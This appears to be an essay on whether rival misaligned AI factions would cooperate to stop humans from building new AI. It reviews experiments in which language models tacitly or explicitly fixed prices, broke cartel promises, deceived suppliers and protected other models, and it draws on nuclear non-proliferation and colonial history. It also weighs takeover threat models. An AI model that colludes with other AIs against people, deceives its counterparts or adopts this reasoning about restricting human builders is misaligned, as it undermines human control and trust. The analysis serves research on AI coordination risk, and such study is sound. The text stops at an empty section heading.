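Merging would be much harder to reverse than a ban, because a faction that had handed over everything couldn't leave if it discovered a mistake. Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, considered a similar choice for human developers between building one joint AI and building separate ones designed to avoid conflict. Torges thought the joint AI seemed better for the world, but saw at least weak reasons for developers to prefer building their own. Some AIs might also be unable to merge. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* gives the example of an AI that lets humans shut it down, which apparently couldn't merge with one that doesn't.

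Mergers between AI factions might stop at two blocs. One reader of Ruthenis's post expected AIs that cared partly about humans to form one coalition and the rest to form another. Dai gave a different reason. Minds that couldn't build a joint successor might instead rewrite themselves to share the same goals, with a trusted third party to check that they had done it. The last two blocs would have no third party left. A human laboratory that both could inspect might serve as one, if it could build an AI capable of checking them. Until the blocs merged, each would still have a rival to use human builders against.

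## How do today's AI agents behave when they must collude, punish or share costs?

Ruthenis and Dai were writing about AIs far more capable than today's, which researchers can't test. Researchers can, however, have current language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, play games in which each player gains by cheating but everyone loses if they all cheat. Nobody seems to have published a game in which several AIs decide whether humans may build another AI. In the existing experiments, the models sell soft drinks, pay into a common fund or divide points.

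People trained these models partly on text that discusses the same games. The players are often copies of one model, and nothing happens to a model that loses. The results are therefore better evidence of how much behaviour varies with training and instructions than of what an AI faction would do if its survival were at stake.

### Keeping prices high without talking

Joint restriction can be tacit, with no treaty. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that language models can tacitly hold back from competing on price. Two simulated firms each had a pricing agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The agents set prices for 300 periods and saw each other's prices after each one. They couldn't send messages, and nobody told them that their competitor was a computer. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion.

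Prices settled above the competitive level, at which neither firm could gain by changing its price alone. The size of the gap depended on a few lines of the agents' instructions. With instructions to avoid anything that undermined profit, the two firms together earned nearly as much as a monopolist would have. With a reminder instead that a lower price usually sells more, the average price was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues gave the first set of instructions to GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. Its average price was 1.79, and the firms made about 43 percent of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought.

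The agents kept prices high partly because they feared retaliation. They wrote plans for themselves between periods, and when these plans mentioned price wars, they were nearly always about avoiding them. Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had the agent set its price again. Over 3,024 trials, the replacement raised prices by about 5 percent of a monopolist's markup.

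The agents retaliated only mildly. Even with the instructions that produced the highest prices, the estimates imply that if one agent permanently cut its price by 10 cents, the other would cut its own by only about 2 cents. The five-faction game relied on a much harsher threat, that everyone would sponsor human builders from then on. The pricing agents still kept prices up, perhaps because they expected harsher retaliation than they would have faced.

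Impatience makes cheating more attractive in the five-faction game, but when Fish and colleagues told the agents that earlier profit was always better than later profit, the average price hardly changed. The agents' plans mentioned price wars more often, possibly because the instruction drew their attention to the future. Calculations based on discount factors may therefore predict the behavior of models like these poorly, though they might work better for a more careful reasoner.

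This experiment is some of the best evidence that AIs could restrict human builders without an explicit agreement, but its setup made restraint easy. Each agent saw its rival's price every period, whereas a faction could ship chips to a government in secret. The agents were also copies of one model with the same instructions, so they were likely to reason alike. When Fish and colleagues gave the two agents different instructions, both firms still made more profit than they would have under competition, but the agent whose instructions mentioned selling more at a lower price undercut the other and earned more.

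Language models can also divide a market. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which simulated firms sold several goods and came to specialise in different ones, again without sending messages. This resembles Stigler's remedy of giving each cartel member a fixed share. Each AI faction might similarly take charge of the humans in one region, which would make it easier to tell which faction had let a new laboratory open.

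### Price-fixing by email

Models that can talk to each other have formed explicit cartels and broken them. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by the AI evaluation company Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian news account, describes a July 2026 vending-machine test that put Claude Opus 5 against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. The models knew that their competitors were AIs, but not which ones. All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight.

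Opus accused Sol of manipulation but said it wouldn't report Sol to the simulation's management, because it considered Sol's conduct competitive rather than fraudulent. Opus then matched the price of $2.14, and Sol asked management to punish or disqualify Opus for breaking the agreement. Management never intervened, and rival AI factions would have no higher authority to complain to.

Sol's breach was visible, and Opus discovered it within a day. Under the invented numbers in the five-faction game, discovery that quick would easily have deterred cheating. But matching the price was a weak punishment. If the retaliation had ended there, Sol would have gained a day of extra sales, and its profit per bottle would have fallen only from 65 cents to 64. The equivalent for a ban on backing human builders would be to let every other faction back one small laboratory because the first had done so,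 which might not deter anyone.

Models' tendency to form cartels has changed from one release to the next. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel to fix prices in the Arena. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less often. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) described five games between Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable proposed every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations, and GPT-5.5 always refused. In other business simulations, Fable formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

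Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. But Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) found no collusion in four games among those three models. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and rejected it each time. All three models still deceived their suppliers, so general honesty doesn't explain the lack of collusion.

If a habit can disappear between two versions of Claude, it is weak evidence about AIs in general. The models' reasons for refusing to fix prices may also not apply to a ban on human builders. Price-fixing is a well-known crime, and Fable called it "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", though later in the same run it proposed price-fixing as market stabilisation. No comparable law forbids AIs from agreeing to keep dangerous technology from people, so a model that refuses to fix the price of water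 might consider such an agreement responsible.

### Paying to punish a free rider

Matching a rival's price cut takes little effort, but destroying a human laboratory or cutting off its sponsor could heavily burden whoever does it. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models would give up something of their own to enforce cooperation.

Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Each round, a player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common fund, which grew by 60 percent before the group split it equally. With all seven in one group, a player got back about 0.23 of each token it contributed, so each player did best by contributing nothing, although the group as a whole did best if everyone contributed everything. Players could choose a group that let them spend one token to reward another player with one token, or to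 punish another player by taking away three.

The table shows some of the results next to those of an earlier experiment with people. A free rider is a player that contributed five tokens or fewer.

| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Share who were free riders | Punishments for each reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 18.3 | Near zero by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
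| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |

The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concluded that reasoning models cooperated less, and often justified contributing nothing on the grounds that this maximised their own payoff. If more capable AIs reasoned like this about human builders, each would leave the others to enforce a ban.

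But this conclusion rests on OpenAI models from late 2024 and early 2025, and not all of them fit it. As o3-mini's reasoning effort rose from low to medium to high, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens, though the high-effort figure comes from a single run. Yet members of the high-effort group earned about 37 tokens a round, fewer than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. One likely reason is that each punishment destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target.

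Every model used more rewards than punishments, while people did the opposite. Factions that behaved like these models would reward one another for leaving human builders alone rather than attack a faction that sponsored them, even though these rewards might encourage sponsorship.

Players' identities also changed every round, so nobody could track a free rider's reputation from one round to the next, and the players couldn't talk to each other. AI factions would know who their rivals were and could discuss what to do about them.

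Punishment by language models may not deter anyone. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), allowing players to punish each other slightly reduced contributions, and the players that contributed most tended to receive more punishment. There was almost no link between how much punishment a player received in one round and how much it gave in the next, whereas people who are punished for free riding often retaliate. If AI factions behaved like these models, attacking human builders backed by a rival would be safer, but the threat of punishment meant to stop factions from backing such builders would also be weaker. Converting the models' written decisions into numbers adds some uncertainty to the findings.

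### Promises among several rivals

In the board game Diplomacy, seven European powers negotiate in private and then move at the same time. A player usually needs another's help to take territory, but no promise is binding. When language models played the game in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), they broke 60 to 78 percent of their promises to support another player or join an attack. They kept promises to defend or stay neutral more often.

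A promise not to back human builders is like a promise of neutrality, since both are promises to hold back. But the models appeared to promise neutrality when it was easy to keep, and leaving human builders alone is harder if backing them would put a faction ahead of its rivals. The models also betrayed their immediate neighbours more often than they betrayed other players. Neighbours are natural allies early in the game and competitors later, as equally strong AI factions might be. However, Diplomacy encourages betrayal, because a player who never breaks a promise will have trouble winning.

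Models also break promises in games where lying is less expected. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) found that leading models readily break public promises when they gain by it. In one game, players share a lake and can each catch up to five fish, but if they average more than three each, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. Each player's instructions were to maximise its own payout. A faction might not have such a narrow goal, so the result is stronger evidence that a promise alone won't restrain a selfish AI than it is that AIs will be selfish.

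In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) tested what happens when cooperative and ruthless players share a population. They ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 5. Language models played against each other and against simple fixed strategies, and those that scored best got more copies in the next phase.

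In most tournaments, a match had a 10 or 25 percent chance of ending after each round, but in one the chance was 75 percent. A player who cheats gains 2 points at first, then loses 2 in every later round if the other player never cooperates again. By the rule for cartels that Overgaard and Møllgaard used, the threat of this is enough to deter cheating if the chance of another round is at least one half. Cooperation could therefore be sustained in the tournaments with a 10 or 25 percent chance of ending, but not in the one with a 75 percent chance.

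Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative players and retaliated against cheats. OpenAI's models cooperated so readily that they did very badly among hostile players, and in one tournament Gemini's success eliminated them. Claude was the most forgiving and often resumed cooperation after a betrayal. If factions like these agreed to a ban on human AI-building, it would favour Gemini's style, since Gemini could secretly back human builders, expect Claude to forgive it, and punish anyone else who did the same.

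These differences don't seem to be lasting traits of each company's AIs. The models were small and are now outdated. In 2025 the OpenAI models trusted too easily, but the later GPT-5.6 Sol undercut its partners as soon as they agreed to its cartel. Each match also had only two players, so none could team up with another against a third. The tournaments therefore can't show whether several factions would unite to stop one that backed humans.

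### Whether AIs take each other's side

AI factions might find it easier to act against human builders if they preferred other AIs to people. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) found a preference of this sort. When models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose between two products, academic papers or films, one described by a person and the other by a language model, they tended to choose the one described by the language model.

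This may be a preference for a style of writing rather than for AIs as a group. The University of Maryland (2026) summarised a hiring study in which models favoured résumés they had written themselves. Such a preference would divide AI factions from each other as much as it divided AIs from people.

Models may also give more weight to other AIs' opinions. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), a model went along with the majority 13.3 percent of the time when it knew nothing about the group's identity, and 17.4 percent when the experiment set AIs against humans and the majority were AIs. The increase is real but small. In an earlier experiment, people's rate of going along with the majority rose from 32 to 58 percent when the majority belonged to their own group.

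Favouritism is weak evidence about an alliance when the agents give up nothing to show it. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, put 18 models from OpenAI and Anthropic into about 4,400 small societies with arbitrary group labels. A label alone had a large effect on how the models gave points to others, but that effect collapsed once they could keep the points for themselves. The models did favour their own group after watching its members favour one another, but an individual's reputation mattered more than the label.

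If factions behaved this way, a history of working together would matter more to them than both being AIs, and they might favor a human government with a good record over a rival AI with a bad one. Chen also found that nobody could buy a member away from an established group, which suggests that human builders could have trouble splitting a coalition of AIs by offering one of them a better deal. Some weaker models, however, would leave for another group if they were simply invited.

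*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) comes closest to testing a choice between a human ally and an AI one. Three players, each labelled Human or AI, bargained over points, and two could make a deal without the third. When a player labelled Human faced one opponent of each kind, 62.9 percent of its two-player deals were with the other Human. Players labelled AI showed no clear preference. The two kinds of player were in groups with different mixes of labels, which may explain part of the gap, and the experiment involved only labels and small rewards. Still, it suggests that an AI faction seeking human clients might be hindered more by the humans' reluctance than by its own.

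Experimenters also reported in 2026 that some models act to protect other models. Even strong loyalty of this kind wouldn't clearly lead rival AIs to jointly stop humans from building AI, because an AI that cared about AIs in general might want new ones to exist.

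## What did the nuclear powers do when they could arm clients or deny them?

Since 1945, states with nuclear technology have had to decide whether to help weaker countries get the bomb or stop them. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals that could not remove each other, and both had allies that wanted nuclear weapons. They sometimes helped these allies and sometimes refused, but eventually they worked together to keep the technology from other countries.

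The nuclear equivalent of the capacity to build AI is a plant that can produce material for a bomb. An enrichment plant does this by increasing the share of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, and a reprocessing plant does it by extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. A country that has only reactors can generate electricity but can't make bomb material, much as a hospital can run someone else's AI model without being able to train one.

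### From secrecy to a supplier cartel

Both superpowers began with secrecy. An American law of 1946 restricted nuclear collaboration even with Britain and Canada, its wartime partners, and the Soviet Union discouraged nuclear work in Eastern Europe. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) explains that this didn't last because Britain, Canada, France, Norway and Sweden had the expertise to build nuclear plants of their own. These countries had few qualms about selling the technology because they expected the superpowers to deal with any spread of weapons.

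The superpowers then became sellers too, hoping to influence what other countries bought and how they used it. In December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace, which offered nuclear assistance to countries that gave up the bomb. The Soviet Union soon launched a similar programme. *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (Colgan and Miller, 2019) attributes such sharing to competition between the two blocs. Each side publicly shamed the other and tried to outbid it for clients, though they also cooperated. Similar bidding for clients could draw AI factions into supplying human builders even if all the factions preferred secrecy.

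Joint controls came slowly. In 1957 the superpowers established the International Atomic Energy Agency to check that countries used nuclear imports peacefully. But the Soviet Union and its allies refused to open their own facilities, saying that Western powers might exploit the information. AI factions might refuse to show each other their data centres for the same reason. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, signed in 1968, offered civilian assistance to countries that renounced the bomb. India refused to sign, and in May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device.

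The superpowers responded in 1975 by creating the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a cartel. Its members agreed not to sell enrichment or reprocessing plants to countries that had none, and to require intrusive inspections if they made an exception. France and West Germany opposed joining until Washington and Moscow pressed them. After American-led forces discovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq in 1991, the United States persuaded the members to tighten the rules and to insist on inspections of all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, including any the buyer had built itself.

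After the first atomic bomb, the superpowers took thirty years to organise an effective cartel. AI factions could negotiate much faster, but human builders with a sponsor might also need far less than thirty years to train a dangerous AI.

### Soviet help for China

The Soviet Union's nuclear aid to China is the clearest case of a superpower arming a client and having reason to regret it. Between 1958 and 1960 the Soviets trained Chinese technicians and supplied key parts for an enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, says they did this partly because they feared an American attack on China after a crisis over Taiwan, and wanted China to be able to deter one. By the time China tested its first bomb in 1964, the two countries had fallen out.

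By then China had the parts and the trained technicians, so the Soviet Union could no longer stop the programme by withdrawing its support. Gheorghe writes that the Chinese test made the Soviet Union increasingly worried about the spread of nuclear weapons. When Romania wanted a nuclear power plant in 1967, the Soviet Union offered one only if Romania used Soviet fuel and returned it after use.

China's bomb also affected countries outside the original deal. It was India's main reason for developing a nuclear option. In the 1980s, China gave Pakistan, India's rival, enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design. Pakistan then supplied technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. China might have built a bomb without Soviet help, so the Soviet Union isn't responsible for everything that followed. Still, a client that learns to build can become a supplier, and an AI faction that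 equipped one human government might end up with several other human builders it hadn't chosen.

France's help to Israel shows how much a sponsor can do before others react. Beginning in the late 1950s, France built Israel a large reactor and a reprocessing plant, gave it a weapon design, and let Israeli observers attend French nuclear tests. Israel had its first weapon by 1967. The United States strongly opposed an Israeli bomb, but it had few ways left to stop the programme by the time its intelligence agencies understood how far the work had gone.

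### Which states gave help

Kroenig tested what distinguishes states that help others towards a bomb from those that don't. *Exporting the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) covers "sensitive" assistance, which means help with weapon design, large amounts of bomb material, or help in building enrichment or reprocessing plants. The data run from 1951 to 2000. Good Authority's *Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (2008) summarises three results:

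- The stronger a state was relative to the recipient, the less likely it was to help.
- States were more likely to help a country with which they shared an enemy.
- States that were vulnerable to pressure from a superpower were less likely to help.

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also supplied less, while economic motives seemed to matter little.

In a 2010 article, also called *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig gives the reasoning behind these results. He counts a state as strong if it could invade the recipient. Once the recipient has a bomb, the strong state can no longer safely invade it or credibly threaten to. It must spend more on watching the new nuclear power, and could be drawn into crises in the region. Its promises of protection also become less valuable to allies that can defend themselves. A weak state avoids these losses because it could never have invaded. It may gain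 if the new bomb constrains a stronger rival.

The list of sensitive transfers in *Importing the Bomb* fits this account. Kroenig counts twelve recipients, and the United States supplied none of them. The Soviet Union supplied only China, while China and Pakistan helped three countries each. France helped five, giving reprocessing technology to Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan and Egypt, and it was unlikely to invade any of them.

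All the AI factions would be much stronger than human builders, so the first result suggests that they would rarely sponsor any. But Kroenig's reasoning depends on what each supplier would lose, and some factions could lose much more than others. If faction A ran most of a country's ports and power stations and B had no presence there, an AI built by that country would mainly limit A. B would be in France's position, and might therefore prefer to sponsor humans whom A could otherwise control, as the result about shared enemies also suggests.

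The pressure that superpowers put on the states they protect is less likely to restrain AI factions. A state that relies on a superpower for its defence has to consider how its protector will react if it sells a reprocessing plant. The factions are strong enough to survive without a protector, so none could discipline another this way. Smaller AIs that depended on a faction would be easier to restrain.

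*Importing the Bomb* also estimates that states that had received sensitive assistance were about eight times as likely to acquire a bomb in a given year as otherwise similar states. Among states that already had a weapons programme, the estimate is about four times. Iraq, which got little help, spent billions of dollars and tried several ways of enriching uranium between 1981 and 1991 without building a bomb.

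A country's own industry had a larger effect. States above a modest threshold of steel and electricity production were about thirty times as likely to acquire the bomb as those below it. These figures are imprecise, because only nine states acquired nuclear weapons in the period and only three had received sensitive help. Nine of the twelve states that received such help still had no bomb in 2000. If human builders are similar, a ban on helping them would most hinder those with few chips and little expertise. To hold back a country that already made its own chips, the factions would have to do more than refuse to help.

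### Why rivals found it hard to stop selling

Gheorghe describes nuclear trade as a market with buyers, suppliers and "thwarters", the great powers that try to prevent dangerous sales. Buyers do best when there are many suppliers, because they can make them compete. A buyer that invites four of ten possible suppliers to bid can choose from 210 different groups. To win the sale, suppliers cut prices, offer better technology and ask fewer questions about its use.

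The thwarters can stop this by forming a cartel, as firms do when they agree on a price. Gheorghe expects this to be easiest when there is only one great power, since it doesn't have to coordinate with anyone. When there are several, one is more likely to veto a rule or leave enforcement to the rest, and a state that breaks the rules can hope that the others won't agree on a punishment. An advantage of having only two powers is that each can watch the suppliers in its own bloc. Intense rivalry makes coordination harder because each power may want to undermine the other's controls.

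| Great powers | Rivalry between them | Expected spread of nuclear weapons | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | None | Levels off | 1991–2014 |
| Two | Mild | Slows down | 1975–90 |
| Several | Mild | Rises moderately | None |
| Two | Intense | Rises steeply | 1945–74 |
| Several | Intense | Rises most sharply | None |

The record broadly fits. Seven states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, and two more by 1990. From 1991 to 2014, North Korea acquired them and South Africa gave them up, so the total did not change.

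These counts are weaker evidence than they look, because two of the first seven states were the United States and the Soviet Union themselves. Without them, the pace slowed only modestly, from one new nuclear state every six years (five in thirty years) to one every eight years between 1975 and 1990. The number of states seeking the bomb, or the ability to build one quickly, gives Gheorghe better support. It grew markedly early in the Cold War and began to fall soon after the suppliers formed their cartel. By 2014, Gheorghe counted only one state still seeking that ability, Saudi Arabia.

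The main limitation for AI factions is that all the evidence comes from a world with one or two great powers, so the two rows with several great powers are untested. Five AI factions that feared one another would be in the last row, where Gheorghe expects restraint to be weakest, based on reasoning about coordination.

Kroenig and Gheorghe also disagree about why suppliers sell nuclear technology. Gheorghe thinks nearly all of them want a larger share of the market, whereas Kroenig finds little sign of economic motives. They may both be right, because Gheorghe includes ordinary reactors and Kroenig counts only the most dangerous transfers. AI factions could likewise compete for customers by offering finished models and cheap computing, and help humans build AI only when they wanted to weaken a rival. But customers can use those models and that computing to build AI themselves, as India used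 civilian nuclear help to build a bomb.

### India, South Korea and Romania

India wanted nuclear technology from any country that attached no political conditions. Homi Bhabha, who led its programme, accepted an invitation to Moscow in July 1955, just as the United States was arranging to set up a research reactor near Bombay. Indian officials kept the Americans unsure whether India had made a deal with the Soviet Union, and later volunteered details of what Moscow might give them. India also played Britain and France against each other, and got a better reactor design from Britain than France had offered.

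The superpowers competed for the contract partly because both wanted to prevent an Indian bomb, and each feared that the other would be too lax if it won. An AI faction could sponsor human builders for the same reason, even if it would have preferred that nobody sponsored them. It might think a laboratory would be safer using its chips than its rival's, because it expected to supervise the laboratory more strictly.

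That reasoning failed in India, which refused to put its imports under international inspection and made the plutonium for its 1974 explosion with a Canadian reactor and American reprocessing technology. India is not among Kroenig's twelve recipients, so the list probably understates how much the superpowers contributed. According to Gheorghe, an American firm helped design the reprocessing plant, apparently without needing a government licence. Even a faction that refused to sponsor human builders could give them crucial help if it failed to monitor what its subsidiaries and smaller AIs were selling.

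South Korea started later and had much less success. In 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that American allies should do more to defend themselves. This alarmed South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, who decided his country needed at least the ability to build a bomb quickly. He sought reactors from Canada and a reprocessing plant from France. American intelligence estimated South Korea could have a weapon within ten years.

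The United States pressured South Korea and its two suppliers, France and Canada. France agreed to withdraw its offer if it was compensated. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors unless South Korea cancelled the French deal, and the United States threatened to stop funding the reactors it had already sold to South Korea and end all nuclear trade. South Korea began to back down in January 1976 and had abandoned the effort by 1981. This was mostly an American campaign against an American client, and President Park had no Soviet offer to turn to. An AI faction would find it much harder to deny its client the capacity to build AI if a rival were ready to supply it.

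Romania belonged to the Soviet bloc, but the Soviet Union was reluctant to sell it power reactors, so in the 1960s it turned to the West. In 1967 its prime minister told Soviet leaders that Romania did not plan to build nuclear weapons because it couldn't, but probably would if it could. Canada wanted the reactor contract so badly that one of its nuclear officials asked, "Are we that desperate?" Canada won the contract and agreed to supply five reactors of a type that produces more plutonium than the one the Soviet Union had offered.

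Romania also wanted "hot cells", shielded chambers in which technicians can extract plutonium from used fuel. It negotiated with the United States, then bought them from France in 1978, three years after the suppliers had formed their cartel. France offered a lower price and less intrusive inspections. Romanian scientists extracted a small amount of plutonium in 1985, but couldn't expand the work without foreign help.

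Gheorghe attributes the end of Romania's nuclear ambitions after the Cold War to the stronger cartel. But a revolution in 1989 had overthrown Nicolae Ceaușescu, the dictator behind the programme, and his successors might have given it up anyway. The earlier purchases are clearer evidence, because they show that one bloc's suppliers could equip the other bloc's client even when the superpower in charge of that client objected.

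### Rivals that policed their own clients

The cartel is surprising because its two leading members were still enemies. Gheorghe quotes the nuclear analyst Mark Hibbs, who writes that they ran it together without interruption for the rest of the Cold War. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) offers a game-theoretic explanation for this cooperation. Earlier accounts treated the non-proliferation system either as a bargain, in which most countries gave up the bomb in return for benefits, or as a cartel the superpowers imposed on everyone else. Coe and Vaynman argue that neither the bargain nor the cartel would have worked without the other.

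Some countries will want the bomb whatever benefits they receive, so stopping them requires coercion. A superpower that coerced them alone would carry the whole burden, and its rival could take advantage. If the United States punished its allies for seeking the bomb while the Soviet Union armed its own, the United States would end up with resentful allies and better-armed enemies. According to Maddux (2017), in *Article Review Forum 68*, a collection of reviews by historians and political scientists, the superpowers colluded to share the burden of enforcement and to prevent either side from exploiting the other. Each could then restrain its own bloc, where it had the most influence, without becoming weaker relative to the other.

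Superpowers can rely on coercion only if few countries have to be coerced. Suppose 100 countries could build a bomb, coercing one takes 10 units of effort, and the superpowers are willing to put in 150 units between them. Coercing all 100 would take 1,000. But if 90 countries comply in return for benefits that take 0.5 units each, the benefits take 45 units and coercing the other ten takes 100, for a total of 145. The coercion also helps to keep the 90 willing because, as Hal Brands, one of the reviewers in the forum, points out, a country is more willing to give up the bomb if it expects the great powers to stop its neighbours from getting one.

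The superpowers therefore sponsored clients while jointly restricting them. The United States sold South Korea reactors and helped defend it, but denied it a reprocessing plant. Each AI faction could likewise protect a group of human governments and let them use good models, but prevent them from training their own. The South Korean case suggests this protection might be essential, because Park wanted a bomb once he doubted the American commitment. In most of Kroenig's statistical models, states with a nuclear-armed ally were also less likely to acquire the bomb.

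H-Diplo/ISSF's *Forum, No. 8* (2015) adds that the superpowers had no noble goal in colluding. According to Coe and Vaynman, they colluded because they had seen earlier proliferation disrupt their own alliances. If Coe and Vaynman are right, AI factions might not cooperate until a human-built AI had damaged some of them. The nuclear powers could learn this way because no new nuclear state was strong enough to overturn the whole order, but the factions might not get a second chance to stop human builders.

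The historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes this explanation. According to Maddux, Nuti thinks Coe and Vaynman neglect the wider Cold War, especially the Soviet Union's gradual achievement of strategic parity, meaning nuclear forces about as powerful as America's. In his view, preventing proliferation was part of a broader settlement between equals. Once the two countries could destroy each other, they had to accept the existing order and stabilise Europe, where the Soviet Union especially feared a nuclear-armed West Germany.

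Nuti's account gives more support to the idea that AI factions would jointly ban humans from building AI. The factions are roughly equal from the start, so they might agree to a ban without first being harmed by a newcomer. But the account also implies that the ban would last only as long as they stayed roughly equal. If one faction began to pull ahead, the others could decide that backing human builders was worth the risk.

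Nuti also stresses that when non-proliferation conflicted with other strategic aims, both superpowers put the other aims first. For example, Harold Brown, President Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, explained that the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being". An AI faction in a dangerous contest could similarly ignore a useful client's training runs without deciding to sponsor them.

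When the United States failed to stop a country it valued from building nuclear weapons, it tried to limit the consequences. It pressed Israel, South Africa and Pakistan to conceal their weapons and not to test them. A faction could similarly ask its human clients to keep a finished AI in one guarded building and never copy it. This would reduce the danger to others and might keep the clients' rivals from demanding AIs too. But the compromise is weak because the AI would have to comply as well as the humans.

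### How far AI factions resemble nuclear powers

During the Cold War, the two superpowers usually wanted to restrict dangerous nuclear sales, but France, Canada and other lesser suppliers made many of them. If only a few comparable AI factions could supply human builders, there would be no lesser suppliers, and each faction would have a superpower's reasons for caution. This would help a joint ban. But five or six factions would not divide simply into two blocs, so it would often be unclear which faction was responsible for restraining a given human government.

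Events after 2014 gave some idea of how a cartel works when more great powers are involved. By early 2019, Gheorghe reports, the United States, Russia and China could not agree on whether to admit India or Pakistan to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and China was supplying Pakistan despite the group's rules. Saudi Arabia was collecting bids from several countries, and could turn to China if the United States or Russia imposed strict conditions. Gheorghe predicted a sharp increase in proliferation. Kroenig had argued in 2010 that Russia and China were reluctant to help stop Iran because an Iranian bomb would threaten them less than it would threaten the United States, and might even benefit them by constraining the United States. AI factions would disagree in the same way over a human laboratory that endangered one of them more than the rest.

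Russia also supplies reactors under "build-own-operate" contracts, which let it keep control of a nuclear plant, including its fuel and waste, from construction to shutdown. The buyer gets electricity but little of the technology. An AI faction would be offering much the same arrangement if it used its own servers to run a model for a human government.

Secret nuclear work was hard to detect even though it needed large plants and unusual materials. Iraq hid a weapons programme until 1991, and France's help to Israel went on for years before American intelligence understood it. AIs could watch far more closely than governments did. But inspectors can weigh uranium to check whether any is missing, and they can't do that with training methods or models that have been copied. The factions would therefore have the best chance of enforcing a ban before training finished.

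A bomb also stays under somebody's control, whereas a new AI might not, so a sponsor would have more to fear from its client's success than the Soviet Union had from China's. For this reason, AI factions would probably be less willing to equip human builders than the nuclear record suggests, and they may be more eager to strike an unfinished laboratory.

The record also doesn't establish that AI factions would offer humans anything for giving up the capacity to build AI. The superpowers gave benefits to most countries because coercing them all was impossible. In the example with 100 countries, suppose coercing one took 0.3 units instead of 10. Coercing all of them would then take 30 units, less than the 45 needed for the benefits alone, so the superpowers would not need to bargain. AIs that could guard every human laboratory with a tiny share of their resources would be in the same position.

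If a rival faction defends some of the humans, a faction that tries to coerce them could end up fighting an equal. Those humans would be well placed to demand medicine, protection or the use of powerful models in return for not building their own. But the factions might not keep their side of the bargain. Many countries that renounced nuclear weapons complain that the nuclear powers have not moved towards disarmament as they promised.

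## What did rival empires do about guns for the peoples they were colonising?

Writers on AI disagree about what colonial history implies for weaker people caught between stronger rivals. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) looked at three conquests by Spanish and Portuguese commanders in the early 1500s, in which the invaders fought each other as well as the locals. Hernán Cortés was in Mexico illegally and had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him, and Francisco Pizarro fought a civil war against other Spaniards while conquering Peru. Both won anyway, so Kokotajlo expects that AIs could take over the world while competing fiercely. He has made the same point about European states, which were constantly at war yet divided up Africa, Asia and South America more or less peacefully, often leaving their native allies out of the deals.

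One reply to Ruthenis's *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* disputes this history. The commenter describes colonisation as a race between competitors who cooperated very little, in which native peoples picked different sides. Ruthenis asked how often the colonised ended up better off for it. The commenter said that outcomes varied greatly, but had not claimed that the colonised generally ended up better off. For example, the Cherokees fared much better than the Susquehannocks or the Pequots, probably partly because of which colonisers each chose as allies. The United States still forced most of the Cherokees off their land in 1838.

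The gun trade is a good test of these two views, and its history in Africa supports both in part. Rival empires agreed to keep modern weapons from the peoples they were colonising, as Kokotajlo's view implies, but some also armed those peoples against other empires, as the commenter's view implies.

### The Brussels ban

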